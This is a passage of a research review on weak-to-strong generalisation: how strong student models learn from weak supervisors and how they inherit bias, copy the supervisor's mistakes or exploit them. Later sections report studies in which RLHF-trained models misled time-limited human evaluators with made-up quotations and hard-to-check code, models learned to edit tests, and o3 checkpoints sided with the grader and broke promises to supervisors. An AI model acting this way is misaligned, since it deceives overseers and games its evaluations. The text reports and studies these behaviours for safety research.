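Here t is the minority share in the test data, and k is one more than the number of background features the supervisor uses, so k is at least 2. D measures how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's representation. The factor c is larger when the supervisor had noisier or fewer training labels.

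If u equals ℓ, the student's error is c and the supervisor's is at least 2c, so the student always does better. Liu and colleagues prove that the student also does better when the two representations overlap, given enough weak labels, though by less. If u and ℓ differ, the student has an extra error that grows with the square of the difference, and more weak labels do not remove it. With ℓ = 0.4, u = 0.1, t = 0.5, k = 2 and D = 20, the student does worse than the supervisor, with an error of 2.8c compared with 2.2c.

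To see why the shares should match, suppose the correct weight for a hump is 1. A supervisor trained on 5% unusual photographs has learned a weight of 1.02 for typical scenes and 0.62 for unusual ones. Over its own training mix these mistakes cancel, since 0.95 × 1.02 + 0.05 × 0.62 = 1. A student that cannot tell the scenes apart learns a single weight, the average over the photographs it receives:

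- If 5% of them are unusual, it learns the correct weight of 1.
- If half of them are unusual, it learns 0.82. It is then more accurate than the supervisor on unusual photographs but less accurate on typical ones.

The second student is equally wrong about both groups. Liu and colleagues similarly prove that if the representations are unrelated and the unlabelled data is balanced, the student's errors are the same for both groups even when the supervisor is biased. Equal errors across groups therefore do not show that the student has avoided its supervisor's mistakes.

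If the groups' averages are a distance μ apart and each group has variance σ², the derivation puts the average square of the group feature at σ² + ℓ²μ², but for a mixture of two groups it should be σ² + ℓμ², which is larger. With that correction, a student that cannot tell the groups apart no longer does worse than its supervisor in the numerical example above. But the extra error still grows with the squared difference between the shares, and the student can still do worse than its supervisor on typical examples, as it does with the humps.

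### Birds, faces and household pets

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on real images. They combined five pretrained image networks into ten pairs, with the less accurate network in each pair as the supervisor, and trained only the last layer. They used three standard datasets and made a fourth, BG-COCO:

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Minority share in the imbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
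| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |

In Waterbirds, for example, only 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds appear on land. The test sets were balanced, so a model that relied on the cue would do badly on them.

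When the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data and the data it labelled for the students was equally imbalanced, the students on average outperformed it on all four datasets. When the researchers made the students' data more balanced, up to equal shares, the students' advantage shrank in 32 of the 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. The supervisor had not changed, so the students had become less accurate. This is good evidence for the theory, because balanced training data would normally improve accuracy on a balanced test.

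When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data from zero increased the gain in 36 of 40 combinations. This agrees with the theory too, but is weaker evidence because the change also made the student's data more like the test data.

Results on Waterbirds also contain some error from incorrect ground-truth labels. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), the dataset labels three landbird species as waterbirds.

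### Retraining on confident examples

A trainer who knew which examples were unusual could adjust their share of the training data, but usually nobody has recorded which ones are. Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that does not require this information. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they select the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on their weak labels.

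The second round uses a different loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. If P is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, the usual loss is −log P and the new one is

(1 − P^q) / q

With q = 0.7, a weak label to which the student assigns a probability of 1% has a loss of 1.4, compared with 0.55 for one at 50%. With the usual cross-entropy loss, these values would be 4.6 and 0.69. Training therefore pushes the student less strongly toward labels to which it assigns a very low probability.

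The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average improvements, relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training, were:

| Dataset | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.7% | Not defined |

These figures are relative, so a 7% improvement would take a student from 70% accuracy to about 75%. The largest gain on a worst group was 32%, on Waterbirds with a biased supervisor and balanced unlabelled data.

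In that situation, almost all the confident examples came from the majority group, and nearly all of them had correct weak labels. The selection improved accuracy on the worst group partly by discarding minority examples, which the supervisor had mislabelled. Using all the examples in the second round instead lowered accuracy on the worst group by 8.6 percentage points, while going back to the usual loss lowered it by only 2.4.

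The remedy relies on the student being less confident where the supervisor is wrong. A student that had fully adopted the misleading cue could be just as confident about a cow on sand as about a cow on grass. The researchers chose the number of examples and the value of q by trying several settings. They probably compared these settings on correctly labelled, balanced images, in which case the method also needed some clean labels.

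### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

The data that supervisors label may also differ from their training data in more than the share of unusual examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine.

They first trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the student ended up less accurate than its supervisor. They then tried datasets in which the change arises naturally. Accuracies are percentages:

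| Dataset | What changes | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, everyday objects | Nothing | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 |
| iWildCam, wild animals | Camera location | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| Camelyon17, tissue samples | Hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Time | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 |

On familiar data, the student gained 12 of a possible 20 percentage points over its supervisor. On animals from new cameras it gained 3 of a possible 51, and on the satellite images it did worse than its supervisor. The high ceilings show that the students could have learned these tasks from correct labels, so the failure comes mostly from the weak labels. Plausibly, a supervisor that learned one hospital's staining or one camera's scenery makes consistent mistakes elsewhere, and the student can learn those mistakes.

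The damage varies a lot between tasks. On product reviews by new reviewers, a supervisor with half a billion parameters was 66.3% accurate. Its student, with 14 billion parameters, reached 71.0%, about halfway from the supervisor's accuracy to the ceiling of 75.7%.

Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, trains the student on a weighted mixture of several supervisors and learns the weights during training. It begins with the examples on which all the supervisors agree. With three supervisors, the student's accuracy averaged 51.5% on the three shifted image datasets, compared with 49.7% for equal weights and 46.8% for a single supervisor. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, although it saw no correct labels during this training. In the main experiments, however, the supervisors differed only in their random starting points. If they all relied on the same misleading cue,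 they would also agree on the mistakes it caused, and the student would start by learning those mistakes.

Another approach is to reduce the bias before the supervisor labels anything. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) added penalties for untrustworthy behaviour when training both the supervisor and the student. Fairness and robustness to unfamiliar data then carried over to the student much better than without the penalties, although privacy protection did not.

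### When both models make the same mistakes

The student in these examples can improve on its supervisor because it represents the problem differently. If it had learned the same misleading cue in pretraining, its own knowledge would support the wrong labels.

Goel and colleagues measure how similar two models' mistakes are with a score called CAPA:

similarity = (agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

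Expected agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were independent. For models that are 90% and 80% accurate on yes/no questions, it is 74%, as for the raters in the previous section. If the two models agree 74% of the time, their similarity is 0. If the weaker model makes every mistake the stronger one makes, they agree 90% of the time, and their similarity is 0.16 / 0.26, or about 0.62. On questions with more than two options, two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The score also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

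In the weak-to-strong experiment described in the first section, the researchers also measured how similar the supervisor and student were before training. Students improved more when they were less similar to their supervisor, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this correlation arises because improvement was measured from the student's own initial accuracy. A student that starts far below its supervisor differs from it a lot and also has a lot to gain. After the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35.

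That is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only about 12% of the remaining variation. It also does not prove that different mistakes cause larger gains. Testing this would require making one model less similar to another without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after training on labels from supervisors that were 79.2% accurate. Students trained on correct labels reached 86.3%. Goel and colleagues estimate that combining what these students knew with what the supervisors knew would raise accuracy to 89.2%. A supervisor with different strengths can therefore help even a student that knows more overall.

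Unfortunately, the differences between models seem to be shrinking. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same pattern among 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

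The Colombian study also shows that a panel of supervisors may help little. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one. Some of the shortfall may come from giving weaker models an equal vote.

Choosing a supervisor from a different model family is an obvious precaution. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how much it achieves. They looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

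shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 0.5% of those claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both will be wrong about roughly 2.5%. This overlap cannot exceed 5%, the lower of the two error rates.

Gorbett and colleagues used linear probes to read the judgements of 15 openly available models. Pairs of models from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But pairs from different families still shared errors on 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% within families, and with another type of probe they shared slightly more errors than pairs from the same family (8.9% compared with 8.4%). Choosing a supervisor from a different family therefore doesn't make up for the supervisor being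 inaccurate. These experiments did not train one model on another's labels, so they don't show how often a student would have corrected its supervisor's bias.

### A second way to tell the cases apart

A student can correct a supervisor that relies on the background to separate cows from camels only if it has another way to tell them apart. Being able to recognise the animals themselves is not enough. The linear model of Wu and colleagues showed that a student stops using features its supervisor lacks, even ones it could have used.

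A student that sees both animal and background can still correct a weaker bias. If the supervisor mislabels 30% of the cows on sand and 30% of the camels on grass, a student that learns the majority label for each group makes no mistakes. If the supervisor's error rate in these two groups rises to 70%, the student gets all of their photographs wrong.

More capable models may be better at learning the true rule despite a misleading cue, at least when the labels are correct. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small networks, similar in design to language models, to say whether the sum of a list of numbers was odd or even. The cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. When the cue matched the right answer in 90% of the training examples, two-layer networks learned the true rule in 77% of runs, while one-layer networks kept relying on the cue. Surprisingly,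 the two-layer networks never learned the true rule when the cue matched only half the time.

A two-layer student might still be unable to learn the true rule from a one-layer supervisor. In Chou and Hoang's experiment, the correct labels contradicted the cue in 10% of the examples. A supervisor that relied only on the cue would label those examples by the cue too, so its labels would contain no evidence against it.

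A large pretrained model very probably represents both animals and backgrounds. What it learns from biased labels then depends on which feature is easier to use in training, and that feature may be unrelated to the target criterion. A few clean labels can resolve the ambiguity, but only if they cover photographs where the animal and the background suggest different answers, such as a cow on sand. Adding more correct labels for cows on grass doesn't help, because they fit both the true rule and the one based on background.

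## When does a student learn what the supervisor would say instead of what is true?

A student could learn to predict what the supervisor would say instead of what is true. This is harder to find evidence against than a rule such as "sandy backgrounds mean camels". A correct label for a cow on sand counts against the camel rule, but correct labels don't count against predicting the supervisor, because the supervisor's answer and the true answer are the same whenever the supervisor is right.

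*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with a hypothetical model that has learned to predict what cameras will show. People use the model to choose actions whose predicted results look good, but some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The model may "know" about the tampering, in that its predictions depend on it, even though the video looks fine. The problem is how to train the model to report such facts.

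ARC's standard example is a diamond in a vault. Call a student that answers from everything it knows a truth-reporter, and one that works out what a person watching the video would conclude a supervisor-predictor. ARC's *ELK prize results* compares their answers to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?":

| What happens | What the camera shows | Supervisor-predictor | Truth-reporter |
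|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and hacks the camera | A diamond | Yes | No |

A person who labels both cases from the video will answer "yes" twice. The supervisor-predictor matches both labels, and the truth-reporter matches only one.

### The argument in steps

Applied to weak-to-strong training in general, the argument runs as follows:

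1. The student can work out both the true answer and the answer the supervisor would give.
2. Where the supervisor is right, the two answers are the same, so the labels give no reason to prefer either rule.
3. Where the supervisor is wrong, the label matches the supervisor's answer and not the truth.
4. Training moves the student towards the rule that fits the labels better, unless the other rule starts with a large enough advantage.

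It follows that the student will learn to predict the supervisor unless telling the truth starts with such an advantage.

The truth-reporter might need a very large initial advantage to win. If a rule gives a label probability p, that label adds log₂(1/p) bits to the rule's loss, and training favours rules with a low total loss. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 5% of examples. The truth-reporter does best if it gives its own answer a 95% chance of being the label, which results in an average loss of 0.29 bits per label. A perfect supervisor-predictor has zero loss. After ten labels, the truth-reporter can still win if it started out about seven times as plausible as its rival. After 1,000 labels it is 286 bits behind, so it must have started out 2²⁸⁶ times as plausible.

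A real student that predicts the supervisor's labels would predict only some of the supervisor's mistakes, so its advantage would be smaller. If the mistakes are random, it can't predict any of them and has no advantage.

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considers training a model only on questions that people can answer reliably, to try to keep mistakes out of the labels. Predicting the supervisor's answers then no longer scores better than answering truthfully, but it scores just as well. Which rule the student learns depends on which is more natural for it, and the two rules give different answers only on questions that people could not have answered themselves, which are the ones where the trainer most needs the student.

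Extra clean labels also help less here than in the cows and camels example. A correct label on an example that one reviewer gets wrong is evidence against the rule "answer as this reviewer would", but not against "give whatever answer the training process will score well", which fits any label the trainer could add. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* calls this gaming the loss function. A student that has learned the second rule will do badly wherever the people scoring its answers can't tell good ones from bad.

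### Is the truth simpler?

Premise 4 leaves open the possibility that telling the truth starts with a large advantage because it is simpler to learn. An honest student has to put what it knows into words, while a supervisor-predictor also has to track what the supervisor notices, misses and misunderstands. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* reports that many machine learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect capable models to generalise honestly.

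The truth may not always be simpler to learn than what the supervisor would say. A student whose main task involves predicting people already has a model of them, so using it to answer questions adds little complexity. Translating the student's knowledge into human terms might be harder. A reader's summary under ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* gives the example of a model that represents the world as billions of particles. Finding the particles that make up the diamond could take more work than predicting what a person will conclude from the video.

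*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* raises the possibility that the easiest way to translate between the model's view of the world and a human's is to generate the video the model expects and then infer, in human terms, what could have produced it. A student that does this is translating, but it leaves out everything the video does not show.

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for training methods that would produce a truth-reporter even in such cases. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One group of proposals uses the example of a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. Suppose the thief raises the screen faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames and the video shows nothing odd. The truth-reporter's answers hardly change between the last two attempts, since nearly the same thing happened in both,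 but the supervisor-predictor's answer jumps from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is there". A trainer could therefore penalise students whose answers jump when the model's internal state has barely changed.

ARC objects that small changes inside a model can represent large changes in the world. If a model stores its knowledge as sentences, adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so an honest student's answers would also change sharply.

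Another group of proposals would penalise a student whose internal workings are useful for predicting people. ARC's counterexample is a student that predicts the supervisor but whose workings are scrambled so that nobody can reuse them. Such a student could still be simpler than one that reports the truth. ARC suspects that better data alone can't solve the problem and that training must also take the student's internal structure into account.

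These counterexamples come from a deliberately pessimistic method. ARC rejects a proposal if it can describe any possible situation in which the proposal would fail, even one that may never come up in practice. The counterexamples therefore show that labels do not guarantee a truthful student, but they leave open whether real students will learn to predict their supervisors.

### Students that get worse halfway through training

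Another reply is that training data are finite, so training may end after the student has learned the target criterion but before it learns the supervisor's mistakes, as in the analyses of early stopping.

Experiments by Burns and colleagues with GPT-4 models support this to some extent. In reward modelling, when the student was only slightly stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the correct labels usually rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the student had finished one epoch, a single pass through the data. The student had seen each example at most once, so the fall can't be explained by ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises examples it has seen many times. The student was getting better at predicting the supervisor's labels on new examples, and that made it worse at the task.

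The researchers measured the damage by using correct labels to find the best moment to stop training. On the language tasks, stopping at that point raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with the end of training. Stopping when the student best matched the weak labels recovered only about a third of that gain. In reward modelling, the ideal stopping point raised PGR by only about 5 points, so imitation late in training explains little of the poor performance there. These gains may be slightly too high, because picking the best of many noisy measurements favours those that are high by chance. A trainer without correct labels could not find the ideal stopping point.

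As in the probe experiment, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of yes/no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%. They can both be right on at most 70%, so they must both be wrong on at least 10%. The supervisor is wrong on 30%, so the student repeats at least a third of its mistakes.

This evidence fits the argument but does not prove that any student modelled its supervisor. If a small model tends to label long answers as correct, a student can inherit that error by learning "long answers are correct", without any concept of the supervisor. Students behave the same way on these tests whether they have learned such a rule or modelled the supervisor.

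### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that, on questions the supervisor got wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller ones, even though training rewarded agreement and the researchers did not stop it early. If capacity were all that mattered, larger students should have reproduced more of the supervisor's errors.

The researchers saw the same trend when they measured how much probability the students gave to the wrong labels. They point to earlier work on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), where it proved surprisingly hard to make one model match another's predictions exactly.

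This is the best evidence in these experiments that the truth can be a more natural rule for the student to learn than what the supervisor would say. A large model has learned a lot about science and ethics from its pretraining data but very little about which science questions a particular small model gets wrong. It has to learn those mistakes from the weak labels, and the fine-tuning data may be too limited for that.

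Adding a training term that reinforces the student's own confident answers reduced the copying further. In a handful of cases, the student then gave the correct answer more often than it gave the supervisor's answer, so it had learned the target criterion better than it had learned the labels it was trained on.

### A test with the answer in the prompt

Larger students might not do so well if they could easily predict their supervisors. In the experiment that put the weak label in the prompt, Burns and colleagues added text such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" to every question. The weak label determined whether the text said "correct" or "incorrect", so the student could match the supervisor perfectly by copying that word.

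| Training method | Average PGR, ordinary questions | Average PGR, weak label in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence term | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence term still helped on several tasks, but the uncertainty in its average (±0.108) is larger than the average itself.

The experiment isolates the second part of the informativeness premise unusually well. The students had the same knowledge as before, and the labels were just as accurate. The only change was that the supervisor's answers became easier to predict, and this removed almost all of the improvement.

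However, reading the supervisor's verdict is easier for a student than predicting it. No real trainer would put the verdict in the question, so the result is better read as a limit than as a forecast. Results for real students presumably fall between the two columns, depending on how well the students can predict their supervisors.

Burns and colleagues expected future models to be more prone to imitating their supervisors when those supervisors are people. Language models learn from so much human writing that they get a lot of practice at predicting what people think and say, including their common mistakes. A large model gets no comparable practice at predicting a small one. The rule "answer as a person would" is therefore already salient to the student before it sees any labels. Burns and colleagues warned that their results might be too optimistic for this reason, and suggested checking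 them by having schoolchildren supervise the strongest available models.

### Evaluators who run out of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens when a model trains for human approval and people then judge its answers. They used small models that are now several generations old, on two tasks with known answers:

- **Reading.** Llama 2 7B answered two-option questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two different reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. The other had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.
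- **Programming.** DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote solutions to difficult problems. It received a reward if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

The simple tests stood in for human reviewers, who in a pilot study usually wrote a few simple tests of their own. The tests were a reasonable substitute, since their verdicts correlated with those of human evaluators (0.59) almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). The evaluators' verdicts correlated less well with actual correctness (0.49).

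The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program, earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Both versions answered the same 250 questions on each task. Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' verdicts a lot:

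| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss after training. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so changes in the model's accuracy do not affect it.

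The evaluators' explanations help show why they made more mistakes. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the quotations and statistics it made up were more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read and used fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Many wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to find.

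Lack of effort does not explain the result. The evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on those written before training. The result also wasn't caused by a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the model was trained.

When the models were instead rewarded according to the correct answers, they became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The models could therefore improve at the tasks, and the training method worked, so the problem was what the original rewards measured.

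The study has limits as evidence about weak-to-strong training. The evaluators were weak supervisors mainly because they had so little time, not because the models were more capable. The judgements behind the first reading reward came from people without a time limit, and no human judged the programs during training. The models therefore learned to satisfy a substitute for human judgement rather than to exploit these particular evaluators, and what they learned also worked on people who had no part in training. More time or better tools might have helped the evaluators, and Wen and colleagues did not test how the results vary with evaluators' skill.

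The study also does not show that the models knew their answers were wrong. If persuasive arguments earn more reward, trial and error is enough to make a model's arguments more persuasive. The researchers tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations, using a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had trained to write flawed code. On their own model, it did little better than guessing. The model may not have represented its programs as wrong, or it may have done so in a part of the activations that the method did not measure.

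### Copying mistakes and exploiting them

A student that copies its supervisor's mistakes ends up about as good as the supervisor. This happened in the experiment with the label in the prompt, where PGR fell to zero but not far below it. A student that exploits the mistakes can do much worse, like the model that learned to put "python" in its answers.

Suppose a reviewer approves every correct program and also every program that passes two simple tests. On a hard problem, 1% of the student's programs are correct, about 5% are wrong but pass the simple tests, and the other 94% are wrong and fail them. The reviewer judges about 95% of these programs correctly. If the student were trained as a classifier on a fixed set of these verdicts, it would be right at least about 95% of the time on similar programs, even if it copied every mistake.

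Suppose instead that the student writes programs and training reinforces the ones the reviewer approves. The student stops writing programs the reviewer rejects. Correct programs and plausible wrong ones get the same reward, so training doesn't favor either, and there could still be five wrong programs for every correct one. In that case, the reviewer would approve all of them and be right about only 17%. An accuracy of 95% measured before training would no longer apply to the programs the student writes, even though the reviewer's standards have not changed.

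In this example, the student only has to produce more of what the reviewer approves, which it can do without predicting the reviewer. Exploitation can therefore happen without the failure described in the argument about truth-reporters and supervisor-predictors. A student that can predict the reviewer would probably find such programs faster, since it would not have to come across them by chance.

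A high PGR on a fixed test set does not rule out exploitation. Burns and colleagues measured how well students classified given examples, but they did not train another model against the students' judgements. They left this for future work, and their broader plan assumes that the criterion a student learns will either hold up under such training or not need to.

### Learning what the grader rewards

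A model that tries to please its grader, the process that scores its outputs, behaves just like an honest model as long as the grader rewards honest behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about its grader and measuring whether its behaviour changes too.

The researchers taught the model what the grader wants by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. Putting this information in a prompt would not work well, because a capable model may recognise a test and act accordingly. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code, such as list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python), and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other version reversed these preferences. The documents described only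 the preferences, not how any AI model behaved.

The conflict between the two preferences matters because, in early experiments, the researchers described only one party's preferences, and models inferred that other parties shared them. A model that used more list comprehensions in those experiments might have been trying to help the user.

The measure of how far a model sides with the grader is

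gap = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂)

where R₁ is how often the model uses list comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the users do not, R₂ is how often it uses them when the preferences are reversed, and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users. Using logits allows a fairer comparison between habits that are already very common or very rare and those that are not.

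Højmark and colleagues first tried this on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the party each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. How much they favored one party over another changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, such as between users and OpenAI's leadership. So the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any instruction they read about.

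The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it can finish its work only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The models broke the promise this often:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
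|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The rate fell to 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that its developers did not. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

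Training that rewards cheating seems to make models follow a grader's preferences more. The safety group Redwood Research had trained two openly available models on programming tasks where they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problem. On short Python tasks, the average effect of the grader's preference on the use of list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

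These results bear on the first premise of the argument because they show that a model can distinguish what the grader rewards from what users or developers want, and act on the difference. They also suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the rule of doing what the grader rewards. This can happen even if the grader never makes a mistake, because a model that correctly predicts its grader always gets the reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training examples do not necessarily solve the problem, since a model that works out what each one rewards will do well on all of them.

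These results do not show how often weak labels produce such a model. The o3 run was not a weak-to-strong experiment, nobody measured how many mistakes its grader made, and the conflict between grader and developers came from invented documents. The evidence for an increase during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. On some of those tasks, the increase was small or uncertain. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check.

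There are signs of similar behaviour elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, which suggests it had been using the representation.

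A student that gives the supervisor's answer may still represent the correct one internally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Simple probes on the models' middle layers could still recover the correct answers, even on harder problems than the probes were trained on. However, fine-tuning also required these models to answer correctly when "Bob" was absent, which encouraged them to retain the correct answers. A student whose supervisor makes the same mistake every time gets no such encouragement from its training.

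## How much can the student's own knowledge make up for poor labels?

If a student learned the target criterion in pretraining, the labels only have to distinguish it from the other concepts the student could apply. The number of labels needed depends largely on the student's prior probability for each concept.

Suppose a student could judge programs by any of eight concepts, such as safety, correctness or speed, and assigns all eight the same probability. Identifying the right one takes three bits, because 2³ = 8, so three correct yes/no labels are enough if the trainer picks the programs well.

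This count holds only if safety is one of the eight concepts. If it isn't, the student will learn whichever concept fits the labels best, perhaps correctness. The labelled programs must also separate safety from the other seven. If every safe program in the set is tidy and every unsafe one is untidy, safety and tidiness fit the labels equally well, no matter how many correct labels there are.

Random errors increase the number of labels needed, but only slightly when errors are rare. A yes/no label that is wrong 20% of the time carries at most about 0.28 bits, so getting three bits requires at least 11 labels. If 40% of the labels are wrong, it requires at least 100.

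Real students don't start out assigning every concept the same probability. A concept is salient if it is easier to find in the student's internal representations than other concepts that fit the labels. Suppose tidiness is so salient that the student initially assigns it 64 times the probability of safety, a head start of six bits. If the supervisor is right on 70% of the programs where the two concepts imply different labels, each such label shifts the odds towards safety by about half a bit on average, so about 12 of them cancel the head start. But if the supervisor is right on only 30% of those programs, each label on average shifts the odds further towards tidiness.

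### Measuring salience

Researchers have no agreed measure of salience, and Burns and colleagues listed how to define it well as an open question. One rough indication is how few examples a model needs. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. The five examples did little for most models, but on many of the tasks they worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest ones. When the five labels came from a weak supervisor, the largest students did about as well as students fine-tuned on weak labels, or better.

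The team also tried to make a concept more salient without adding labels. Before training a reward model on weak labels, they fine-tuned the student on the text of the conversations and candidate replies, without indicating which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. The preference labels had not improved, so the gain came from the student. But people or stronger models wrote some of the replies, so the text may also have taught the student something new.

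Another measure is how well a linear probe can read the correct answers from a model's activations. Burns and colleagues trained probes on correct labels and averaged the results over several language tasks:

| Model and training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained student | 72% |
| Probe on the student after fine-tuning on weak labels | 78% |
| Student fine-tuned on correct labels, no probe | 82% |

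Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels therefore made the right answers easier to find. The probe on the weakly trained student was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the student represented more of the truth than its answers showed.

Yao and colleagues used probes to study how this develops during pretraining. Their students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and models with about a billion parameters supervised them on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The early failures described in the first section lasted for about 15 Pythia checkpoints, and the later gains eventually levelled off. The accuracy of a linear probe on a checkpoint was a better predictor of how well weak-to-strong training would work than the usual pretraining loss. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in how well the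 training worked.

That figure probably overstates what probes can predict in general. The students in this experiment were linear classifiers on top of a frozen model, so they used the same activations as the probe in much the same way. Fully fine-tuned students might depend less on what a probe can find.

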